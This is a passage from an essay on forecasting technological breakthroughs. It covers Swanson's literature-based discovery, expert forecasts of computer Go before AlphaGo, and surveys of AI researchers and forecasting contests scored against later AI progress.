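All of these studies identify the ingredients after the invention, but Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, identified them beforehand. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) he brought together two groups of medical articles that did not cite each other. One group, of about 25, reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump, and relaxes blood vessels. The other, of about 34, reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too readily. Swanson, who had no medical training, concluded from the articles alone that fish oil might help these patients.

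A controlled trial with 32 patients followed in 1989. Among patients with the primary form of the syndrome, which is not caused by another disease, the median time cold water took to trigger an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes with fish oil. Fish oil did not help patients whose symptoms came from another disease. In 1988, Swanson again used published articles to connect magnesium deficiency with migraine.

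This is good evidence that specialists can miss a discovery even when every part of it has been published. The fish-oil researchers and the Raynaud's doctors each knew their own half, and expertise in one gave them no reason to read about the other. The case supports Yudkowsky's remark that the puzzle looks less complete to people who hold fewer of the pieces, though here nobody held them all. But the missing step took only one inference and one modest trial, whereas the builders of the first aircraft and the first reactor had to make several things that did not yet exist.

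### Recognising ingredients beforehand

Swanson also knew what a useful connection would look like, which made the search manageable. A thousand medical subjects still make 499,500 pairs, and an invention that combines three of them would be one of about 166 million possibilities. Almost all of these combinations are useless. A historian who traces the pill back to its sources looks only at the few lines of research that led to it, not at the others that a chemist in 1940 might have thought equally promising.

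TRACES therefore answers a different question from the forecaster's. It shows how often the science was nearly complete ten years before a successful innovation. The forecaster needs to know how often an innovation follows within ten years when the science looks nearly complete. Suppose there are 100 technologies that people want, of which 10 will arrive in the next decade. The science looks nearly complete for 9 of those 10, in line with TRACES, but it also looks nearly complete for half of the other 90. Then 54 technologies look ready and 9 of them arrive, so the chance for a technology that looks ready is

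9 ÷ (9 + 45) ≈ 17%.

That is only slightly better than the 10% one would start with. If only 5 of the other 90 looked ready, the chance would be 9 in 14, or 64%. The chance depends on how often technologies look ready and then don't arrive, which neither TRACES nor Project Hindsight counted. Fusion in 1955 and artificial intelligence in 1973 would both have counted as such cases. For artificial intelligence, Michie found that each of his seven abilities already existed in some program.

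The ingredients for a breakthrough often exist before it happens, but that alone rarely counts against a forecaster who missed it. She must also have had some reason to know which ingredients mattered. Bohr had no such reason in 1936, but Newcomb did, because people were already flying gliders made of the ordinary materials he thought inadequate.

Forecasters who do make a list of missing pieces face the opposite danger, which is that they list the pieces for only one way of doing the thing. In 1939 Bohr judged the prospects of a bomb by the difficulty of separating uranium-235. The Manhattan Project tried several methods of separation at once, and also made plutonium, an element that nobody had yet discovered when he spoke. If there are four independent routes to a goal and each has only a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

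1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

An expert who carefully examined any one of those routes and correctly judged it unlikely to work would still have been wrong to conclude that the goal was unlikely to be reached.

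## Computer Go, 2014 to 2016

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional at the board game Go on a full-sized board without a head start. Seventeen months earlier, in May 2014, Rémi Coulom had told *Wired* magazine that this would take about ten years. Coulom's program Crazy Stone was one of the strongest of the time, and he had helped to invent the search method that all the best programs used. Most of the methods behind AlphaGo had already been published when he made his forecast.

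### Why chess methods failed at Go

Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The combinatorial explosion that Michie described is far worse here than in chess. With the typical numbers of choices per move and moves per game that Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) give in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, the number of possible games comes to

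chess: 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³

Go: 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰

No computer can search every possible game of chess or Go. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. Adding up values doesn't work in Go, where all stones are alike and a single extra stone can decide whether a large group survives. Strong players judge positions well but often can't explain how, so programmers could not turn their judgment into rules.

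Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom and others introduced in 2006, avoids the problem. The program plays a position out to the end many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, give the example of a move A that wins 73% of the random games and a move B that wins 54%. The program ranks A higher and runs more of its later simulations on the replies to it.

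Their program Fuego used this method to beat a top professional in 2009 on a small 9-by-9 board. In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, on the full board, but with a four-stone head start.

### What specialists expected

Brundage (2016) collected several of the forecasts below, including Coulom's, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, and knew of no rigorous survey of specialists. The 1997 forecast appears in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, the forecast for 2035 in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, and Diamond's in Smithsonian Magazine.

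| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* article | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years, or longer | 2097 or later |
| A writer on computer games | Before AlphaGo | 2035 | 2035 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Better than any human in four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | May 2014 | About ten years | 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a form of poker | Early 2015 | Better than any human in five years at most | 2020 or earlier |
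| Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association | Recalled in 2016 | Five to ten years | 2021 to 2026 |

In July 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues noted that progress had slowed. They believed that programs would "eventually" play as well as the best humans, but gave no date.

DeepMind's paper calls the victory a feat that people had thought at least a decade away. Two of the three sources it cites are from 2000 and 2002. A forecast of at least ten years was correct in either year, because the feat took at least thirteen more. Only the third source, the *Wired* article with Coulom's estimate, supports the idea that specialists were surprised.

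Brundage, who studies progress in AI, said publicly before the result that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified. Game-AI specialists at a gathering around the start of 2015 generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Bowling's answer is hard to compare with Coulom's because important papers came out between the two.

### The ingredients and their dates

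| Ingredient | Date | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from self-play | 1994 | A backgammon program taught itself to play at master level, and researchers tried small neural networks on Go |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | Go programs soon reached strong amateur level with it |
| Move prediction to guide the search | 2007 | Crazy Stone learned patterns from expert games and predicted 35% of expert moves |
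| Deep convolutional networks | 2012 | They greatly reduced errors in recognising images |
| Graphics processors | By 2012 | Chips designed for video games could train large networks quickly |
| Deep networks that predict expert moves | December 2014 | Two teams published them independently |
| A network that judges positions accurately | 2015 | DeepMind trained one for AlphaGo |

A convolutional network passes small filters over a grid, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. A deep one has many layers, each building on the patterns the previous one found. A Go board is a grid, so the network can process it much like a small picture.

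Coulom made his estimate before the last two ingredients existed. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) suggested that pattern recognition might be the "missing element" that would close the gap with human players. Their network predicted 44% of expert moves. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, released the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reached 55% with theirs, about as accurate as a strong amateur. Without looking ahead, their network matched a Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move. When they added tree search, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

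That month, *MIT Technology Review* wrote that Go was "about to fall" to machine learning, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014).

### How AlphaGo combined them

DeepMind built AlphaGo in four steps:

1. **Imitating experts.** A policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted their moves 57% of the time.
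2. **Playing itself.** A copy of this network played against its own earlier versions. Training made the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely. The copy went on to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. **Judging positions.** The improved copy then played millions of games against itself, and DeepMind used positions from them to train a second network, the value network, to predict who would win.
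4. **Searching.** During a game, AlphaGo explores a tree of possible moves, using the policy network to choose which moves to look at and the value network to judge where they lead.

At each point in the tree the search follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the search's earlier visits to that move, and u is a bonus:

u ∝ P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits. Suppose the policy network gives one move 40% and another 5%. Before any visits, the first has a bonus eight times as large. After nine visits to it, its bonus has shrunk to the equivalent of 4%, so the search will try the second move unless the first has shown better results. The policy network thus directs the search without ruling anything out.

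When the search reaches a new position, it averages two estimates of who is winning, one from the value network and one from a single fast simulated game, as in the older programs. It then updates Q for all the moves that led there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

The original policy network worked better in the search than the copy that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues think this is because human experts choose a wider variety of promising moves, while the copy concentrates on one.

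### The results

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games between 5 and 9 October 2015. Fan won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

DeepMind also compared programs on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Player | Elo rating | Hardware |
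|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 | 1,202 ordinary and 176 graphics processors |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 | – |
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 | 48 ordinary and 8 graphics processors |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 32 ordinary processors |
| Zen | 1,888 | 8 ordinary processors |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 16 ordinary processors |
| Fuego | 1,148 | 16 ordinary processors |

The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It was at best evenly matched with Fan Hui, so he played a version that ran on many machines.

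### Could specialists have known?

Some of the late forecasts clearly came from overlooking a relevant technique. The writer who predicted 2035 reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if expert players were unable to explain their judgement. But a network can learn from the experts' moves without an explanation, and researchers had been training programs that way for years. Schaeffer and colleagues expected progress from randomness "with a dash of knowledge", such as small patterns of stones that programmers would supply. They did not mention deep networks, which had transformed image recognition two years earlier.

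But specialists also had evidence against neural networks. Several teams had tried them on Go since 1994 and produced only weak programs. One group concluded in 2003 that predicting moves locally was not enough to play a strong game. In 2008, a small network built by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair predicted about 35% of expert moves but still could not play at a reasonable level.

Maddison and colleagues, with Sutskever now among them, found out why. They trained networks of different sizes and had each play GnuGo, an older program:

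| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97.2% |

A network at the level of the 2008 attempt loses nearly every game, so the old failures were little evidence of what a larger network could do. Nobody could be sure without training one, but the test took fairly little computing power. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained a similar network on four graphics processors in about two weeks. As with Szilard's search for neutrons from uranium, specialists could have done the decisive experiment earlier if they had thought it worth trying.

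An outsider may have seen this before most of them. After the December 2014 papers, the economist Arnold Kling wrote in *How Computers Might Conquer the Game of Go* that he had proposed a very similar strategy six months before. That would be within weeks of Coulom's estimate, though proposing a strategy is much easier than knowing that it will work.

The value network was harder to foresee. Many researchers had concluded that no program could learn to judge Go positions, and DeepMind's first attempt seemed to confirm this. The network was trained on complete human games and memorised their results, so its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by training it on only one position from each of 30 million self-play games, which brought the errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Until then, a specialist who knew all the published work could reasonably have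 doubted that a value network would succeed.

Programs without a value network were improving too. Tian and Zhu, working at Facebook, combined their network with tree search and reached an amateur rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. A new version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. After December 2014, several teams were building Go programs with neural networks, but only DeepMind's had reached professional level.

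This is the best support so far for the claim that experts give late dates because they overlook what exists. In May 2014, the missing step was mostly to apply a known kind of network to a known problem, and people who made forecasts after someone had tried this tended to be more optimistic. This evidence doesn't show that Coulom overlooked anything, because his reasons are unknown. He had used move prediction in his program since 2007, and in 2010 he published work on Go with Aja Huang, who later became one of AlphaGo's main developers.

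### Money and hardware

Most Go programs were the work of one person, a pair or a university group. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people at a company that Google had bought in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million. Training the networks took about a month in all on 50 graphics processors. Brundage argues that people should account for this effort before calling AlphaGo's victory a sudden advance in methods.

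He points out that AlphaGo with a single graphics processor was rated only about 2,200, not far above Crazy Stone. The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaGo, which had two seconds a move in that test, while Crazy Stone had five in the main tournament. Still, the same program went from strong amateur to professional level with more hardware.

More hardware would not have done the same for the older programs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that doubling the computing power of a Go program added around 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. To reach Fan Hui's rating, Crazy Stone would have needed at least

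(2,908 − 1,929) ÷ 100 ≈ 10 doublings,

or about a thousand times the computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes twenty years. Someone who expected no new methods could therefore have reasonably given a date in the 2030s.

Coulom may have assumed that small teams would continue to do the work. If so, he was wrong partly because he didn't foresee Google's funding, much as a physicist in early 1939 could not have counted on wartime funding. Google had already bought DeepMind by May 2014, but its interest in Go was not yet public.

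### Extrapolating the ratings

Yamashita made the most accurate forecast in the table by extending the trend in program strength. He was one year early if the match against Lee Sedol counts as when programs overtook people. Brundage cautions that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have given a later date if he had repeated the forecast in 2014.

Anyone could have made a similar calculation. Grace found that the best programs were gaining about one amateur grade a year. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats the highest professional rank as equal to amateur 9 dan and a four-stone head start as worth 3.5 grades. Crazy Stone's win over Ishida, who held that rank, therefore suggests a strength of about

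9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan

in March 2013. Fan Hui's rank corresponds to about 6.7 dan. At one grade a year, a program would have reached his level in mid-2014 and that of the best players in the autumn of 2016.

The gap is larger when measured by Elo ratings. DeepMind equates one amateur grade with about 230 points, so Crazy Stone in 2015 was more than four grades below Fan Hui. Brundage puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500 points, nearly seven grades above Crazy Stone. At the same rate of progress, programs would have reached Fan Hui in about 2019 and Lee in about 2022.

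| Method | Fan Hui's level | Best players' level |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap game of 2013, one grade a year | 2014 | 2016 |
| Elo ratings of 2015, one grade a year | 2019 | 2022 |
| Elo ratings of 2015, half a grade a year | 2023 or 2024 | 2028 or 2029 |
| What happened | October 2015 | March 2016 |

The last calculation assumes that progress had slowed by half, and it gives almost exactly Coulom's date for a first win against a professional. Plain extrapolation therefore did better than his estimate only if the forecaster trusted the longer trend over the recent slowdown. One reason to trust the longer trend was that much of the past improvement had come from new ideas such as Monte Carlo tree search. Extending the trend allowed for more such ideas without requiring the forecaster to predict them.

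## The tasks AI researchers dated in surveys since 2016

Writers collected several of the Go forecasts only after AlphaGo had won, and each came from a single person. AI Impacts has collected a much larger set in advance through the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it has run since 2016. The survey asks researchers when machines will be able to do dozens of specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Many of the dates they gave have now passed, and nobody chose the tasks based on how the forecasts turned out.

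### Who took part and what they were asked

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest of the four surveys.

| Survey | People invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
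| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 |

The task questions ask when something will be feasible. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define this as the point when one of the best-funded laboratories would need less than a year to make a machine do it, whether or not it chooses to. In 2023 each person dated four of the 39 tasks, so each task drew about 250 answers. The questions came in two forms, and each person saw only one of them:

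- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will the task have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible?
- **Fixed years:** how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years?

Either way, a respondent supplies three points. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, and then average everyone's curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

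Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the task will be feasible within t years, and so on for all n respondents. The group's date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's date. If three people give a task a 90%, 60% and 0% chance of being feasible by 2030, the average is 50% and the group's date is 2030, but the median respondent's date is earlier because their probability has already passed 50% by then.

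The fixed-years form produces later dates, and nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published dates combine the two. A single year also doesn't show how unsure people are, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the curve instead.

### The dates and what happened

The 2016 forecasts in this table come from the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). "Achieved" gives the year of the first convincing public demonstration, which is a matter of judgement for several tasks.

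| Task | Year asked | Median date | Achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by 2019 | Early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Late by a year or less |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Early |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players using only video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Early |
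| Write simple Python programs | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Late by 3 years |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | 2023 | Late by 1 year |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | 2020 | Late by 5 years |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Late by 3 years |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2016 | 2034 | No known attempt at full scale | Open |
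| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2016 | 2049 | Disputed | Unclear |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | Late by 25 years |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 | Late by up to 3 years |
| Fine-tune a language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | 2025 | Late by up to 3 years |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 2023 | 2042 | 2025, disputed | Late by 17 years, if it counts |

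The forecast for the Putnam was the largest clear miss. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems. The best student had scored 90. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected this to take 34 years, but it took less than ten.

Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. He judged from public evidence which of the 32 tasks machines could do by then, and compared the results with the probabilities the researchers had given. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. By his count, the researchers had expected nine of the tasks to be done by then, and ten were.

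Levermore also tested whether the forecasts were generally too early or too late. Making every predicted wait one and a half times as long would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.26, and shortening every wait by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So as of early 2023, there was no sign that the forecasts were too late overall. He warned that his judgements were partly subjective, and that he had probably counted too few successes, because laboratories may have had unpublished results.

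The balance has shifted since then, though the shift is easy to exaggerate. Counting only the achieved tasks would make the researchers look too cautious, so a fairer sample is every task whose forecast date has arrived, achieved or not. By December 2026, that was 21 of the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey.

On a reasonable reading, machines could do twelve of the 21 tasks before the forecast dates: translation, transcribing speech, reading aloud, three kinds of question answering, writing essays, writing Python code, playing Atari games, playing poker and two tests of image recognition. They missed the dates for four: playing Angry Birds, playing StarCraft from the screen, doing laundry, and assembling any Lego set from its instructions. Whether they met the dates for the other five, such as telephone banking and explaining a game-playing program's moves, depends on how strictly one reads the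 question.

If median dates are well calibrated, about half should turn out too late. If the tasks were independent, 12 or more late forecasts out of 21 would occur by chance in a third of such surveys, so that count is not evidence of bias. Seventeen or more, the count if all five unclear tasks came early, would occur less than once in 200. But the tasks are far from independent, since large language models alone account for about half of the twelve. The 2016 forecasts for the following ten years were therefore between well calibrated and moderately late.

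The researchers' dates were too late for language, code and competition mathematics, and too early for the robot tasks. This pattern is more consistent than the overall balance between early and late forecasts. In the older collections of forecasts, by Kahn and Wiener and from the 1990s, predictions about handling information also came true more often than those about physical devices.

More recent forecasts show a stronger tendency to be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' expectations against the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. He says he did too. But 18 months is a short period, and a single run of fast progress would make most groups' forecasts look too late.

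### When a task counts as done

Whether a forecast was late or early can depend on the wording of the task. In the Python question, the system receives only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, a standard method. OpenAI's Codex could write quicksort in 2021, but it had seen many copies of that program during training. A strict judge might say that Codex reproduced a program it had memorized rather than working it out from the examples, in which case the forecast of 2024 may not have been late.

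Atari raises a similar problem. In 2020, DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human reference scores on all 57 games in a standard benchmark, but the survey question is about "all" Atari games, and there are several hundred. As for the machine-learning paper, a leading computational linguistics conference accepted one in 2025 that was largely the work of Zochi, an AI system from the start-up Intology, but people made the figures and tidied the references. The forecast error differs by up to 17 years depending on whether that counts as working without human input.

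Other tasks may have been feasible for years without anyone trying them. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft 2 in 2019 using a special interface to the game, and the company then moved on to other problems. Nobody knows whether the same team could have done it from video of the screen by 2022. If it could, the forecast was accurate, because the question is about what a well-funded laboratory could do, whether or not one has done it. Teaching a program Go from some 50,000 games, roughly as many as Lee Sedol has played, would require very efficient learning, but a laboratory has little reason to pay for it when a program can play a hundred million games against itself.

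A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the task may have become feasible a year or more earlier, so every date under "achieved" is the latest that the task could have become feasible. The late forecasts were therefore at least as late as the table indicates, while some of the early ones may not have been early.

Writing a bestseller is the hardest task to judge. A book's sales depend on its publisher and its author's name as well as its quality, but researchers were asked only whether the text would be good enough. Someone could settle the matter by publishing machine-written novels under a new name for several years, with a human-written control group. Without such a test, the answer remains open to dispute.

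### How the dates moved between surveys

AI Impacts repeated the 32 original tasks in later surveys, so we can see how researchers responded to progress. At first they responded little: Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* and found views much like those of 2016. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the second and third ESPAI surveys.

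From 2022 to 2023 the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. Over 32 tasks that implies a standard error of

2.0 ÷ √32 ≈ 0.35 years

(Grace and colleagues report 0.18), so the average shift is probably real, but it is small compared with the 13-year shift in the same survey's date for human-level AI.

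Grace and colleagues also compared the two years task by task, using only people who had answered in the fixed-probabilities form:

| Task | Reduction in expected wait, in years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Write a bestseller | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Match the best Putnam students | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Write simple Python | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
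| Beat the best Go players after as few games | 1.6 | −1.6 to 4.7 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | −0.4 | −2.7 to 1.8 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

These figures are changes in the wait, and the surveys were about fourteen months apart, so a wait that shrank by 1.2 years means the date did not move. Writing a bestseller is the only one of the 32 tasks whose whole interval lies above 1.2 years. Researchers moved its date the most, and they had just seen a chatbot write fluent prose. The intervals for most other tasks are too wide to tell whether opinion changed.

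However, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later than those given in 2016. Two explanations are less surprising than researchers becoming more pessimistic during some of the fastest progress in the field's history.

Forecast dates can move later just because time passes without a solution. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of being solved each year. The chance that it is still unsolved after t years is 0.9ᵗ, which falls to half after about 6.6 years. A forecaster who knows this will estimate 6.6 years in 2016 and, if the task is still unsolved, 6.6 years again in 2022. Her date has moved six years later, although she made no mistake and learned nothing discouraging.

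The other explanation is the survey method. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, including those that machines could already do. A gamma distribution covers only waits longer than zero, so the published curve puts even a finished task in the future. The fixed-years form makes this worse because its shortest period is ten years. Someone who thinks a task is already done can only answer 100% for all three periods, as would someone who expects it in five years. The later surveys are therefore a poor guide to whether researchers knew what their field had achieved, which would be the most direct test of whether experts overlook existing ingredients of a breakthrough.

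For difficult tasks far in the future, the dates did move earlier. In 2016 researchers expected the Putnam result in 2050 and a bestseller in 2049. By 2023 both dates were within ten years. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the only six tasks that researchers still placed more than ten years away:

| Task | Expected wait from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 years |
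| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 years |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 years |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 years |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 moved the Putnam forecast at least 17 years earlier. That was the right direction but not far enough, since the new date could still have been as much as eight years late. According to the title of AI Impacts' report, the researchers it surveyed in 2024 expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

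### The people who did not answer

The commonest criticism of ESPAI concerns its response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working addresses and heard from 15% of them, down from 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. If people with unusual views on AI are keener to answer, the results could misrepresent the field. The size of this effect depends mostly on the people who stayed silent. Suppose respondents give a task a 50% chance by 2030 and everyone else would have given 40%. The figure for the whole field would be

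0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%,

so the survey would be wrong by nearly the full difference between the two groups.

In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter calculated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on payments of $50 each. The commenter suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and offering $100 each, to get a higher response rate for less money. If 30% had taken part, twice the 2023 response rate, the payments would have come to $120,000 for 1,200 respondents. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking the commenter for a numerical estimate of how large the bias might be.

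Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents, and women 66%. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. But most of these traits had no significant connection with the dates people gave for human-level AI. One exception was that people with a first degree from Asia expected it about 11 years sooner. People in Asia were slightly less likely to respond, which would make the survey's date too late, but by much less than 11 years.

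They also designed the invitation to attract people regardless of their opinions, describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. A trial showed that paying people brought in substantially more responses. A response rate of 10% would have been normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. People who started the survey answered 96% of the questions they saw, so few can have skipped the ones they found silly. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings, and admits that her group's short write-up of the 2022 survey may have encouraged them.

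These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that a small, committed group dominated the survey, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. But respondents may also have differed from other researchers in ways that public information doesn't show, such as how impressed they were by recent progress, and the replies are weaker on this point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If ESPAI did, researchers as a whole would have given later dates than those published, and their forecasts for essays, Python and the Putnam would have missed by even more.

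The 7.6% also points to a weakness that a higher response rate would not fix. In a survey that takes about 16 minutes, most respondents estimated dates for tasks they had thought little about, and many had no special knowledge of those tasks. A computer vision specialist might have had to answer a question about poker. ESPAI therefore measures what the field as a whole expects, but it can't show whether the people who work on a problem expect it to be solved earlier or later than their colleagues do.

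## The forecasting tournament of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid outsiders to forecast progress in his field. He picked four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that developers use to score AI systems. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in each of the next four years. On MATH, a collection of competition math problems, the best system at the time got 6.9% right. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score reached 50.3%.

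In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, specialists and outsiders answered similar questions. The AI Impacts surveys included only researchers, so the XPT is a more direct test of whether specialists predict breakthroughs later than they happen.

### Steinhardt's contests

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
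| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that forecasters had thought 90% likely. They slightly overestimated the result on the altered images.

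Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, on 30 June, the day of the deadline. The record had been about 7% until then, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too optimistic instead of too pessimistic. But the forecasters had also predicted 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so Minerva arrived about three years earlier than they had forecast.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since 60 to 70 people shared $5,000 per benchmark over four years, or about $20 each per forecast. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. Neither explanation applies to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, whom Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast. They thought there was only about a one-in-four chance that models would score above 50.3% even by 2026.

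Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised by how high the Hypermind forecasts were, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But no researchers had written down forecasts that he could check.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. Under the rules in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a score counted if a laboratory officially announced it, even if it never released the model. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within his expectations. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks Steinhardt and Metaculus as the best calibrated and Hypermind's forecasts as the furthest below the results.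 Steinhardt concluded that he had been too harsh on experts. The year before, he had judged them by remarks in hallways, and they seemed to do better when they wrote down numbers and had some reason to get them right.

His reasoning for MATH bears on the claim about unrecognised ingredients. He estimated how much each possible improvement to Minerva would add. For example, he allowed 3 to 5 percentage points, and at most 10, for better step-by-step reasoning, and 4 for a base model with a better balance of size and training data. He later judged that most of these improvements had happened and were about as large as he had guessed, though he had forgotten that bigger models would also learn from more data. The Hypermind forecasters' median for MMLU was 72.5% when, by his calculation, combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%. They had overlooked published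 ingredients and expected progress later than it came. But they were generalists, so this is no evidence that specialists make the same mistake.

### How the tournament worked

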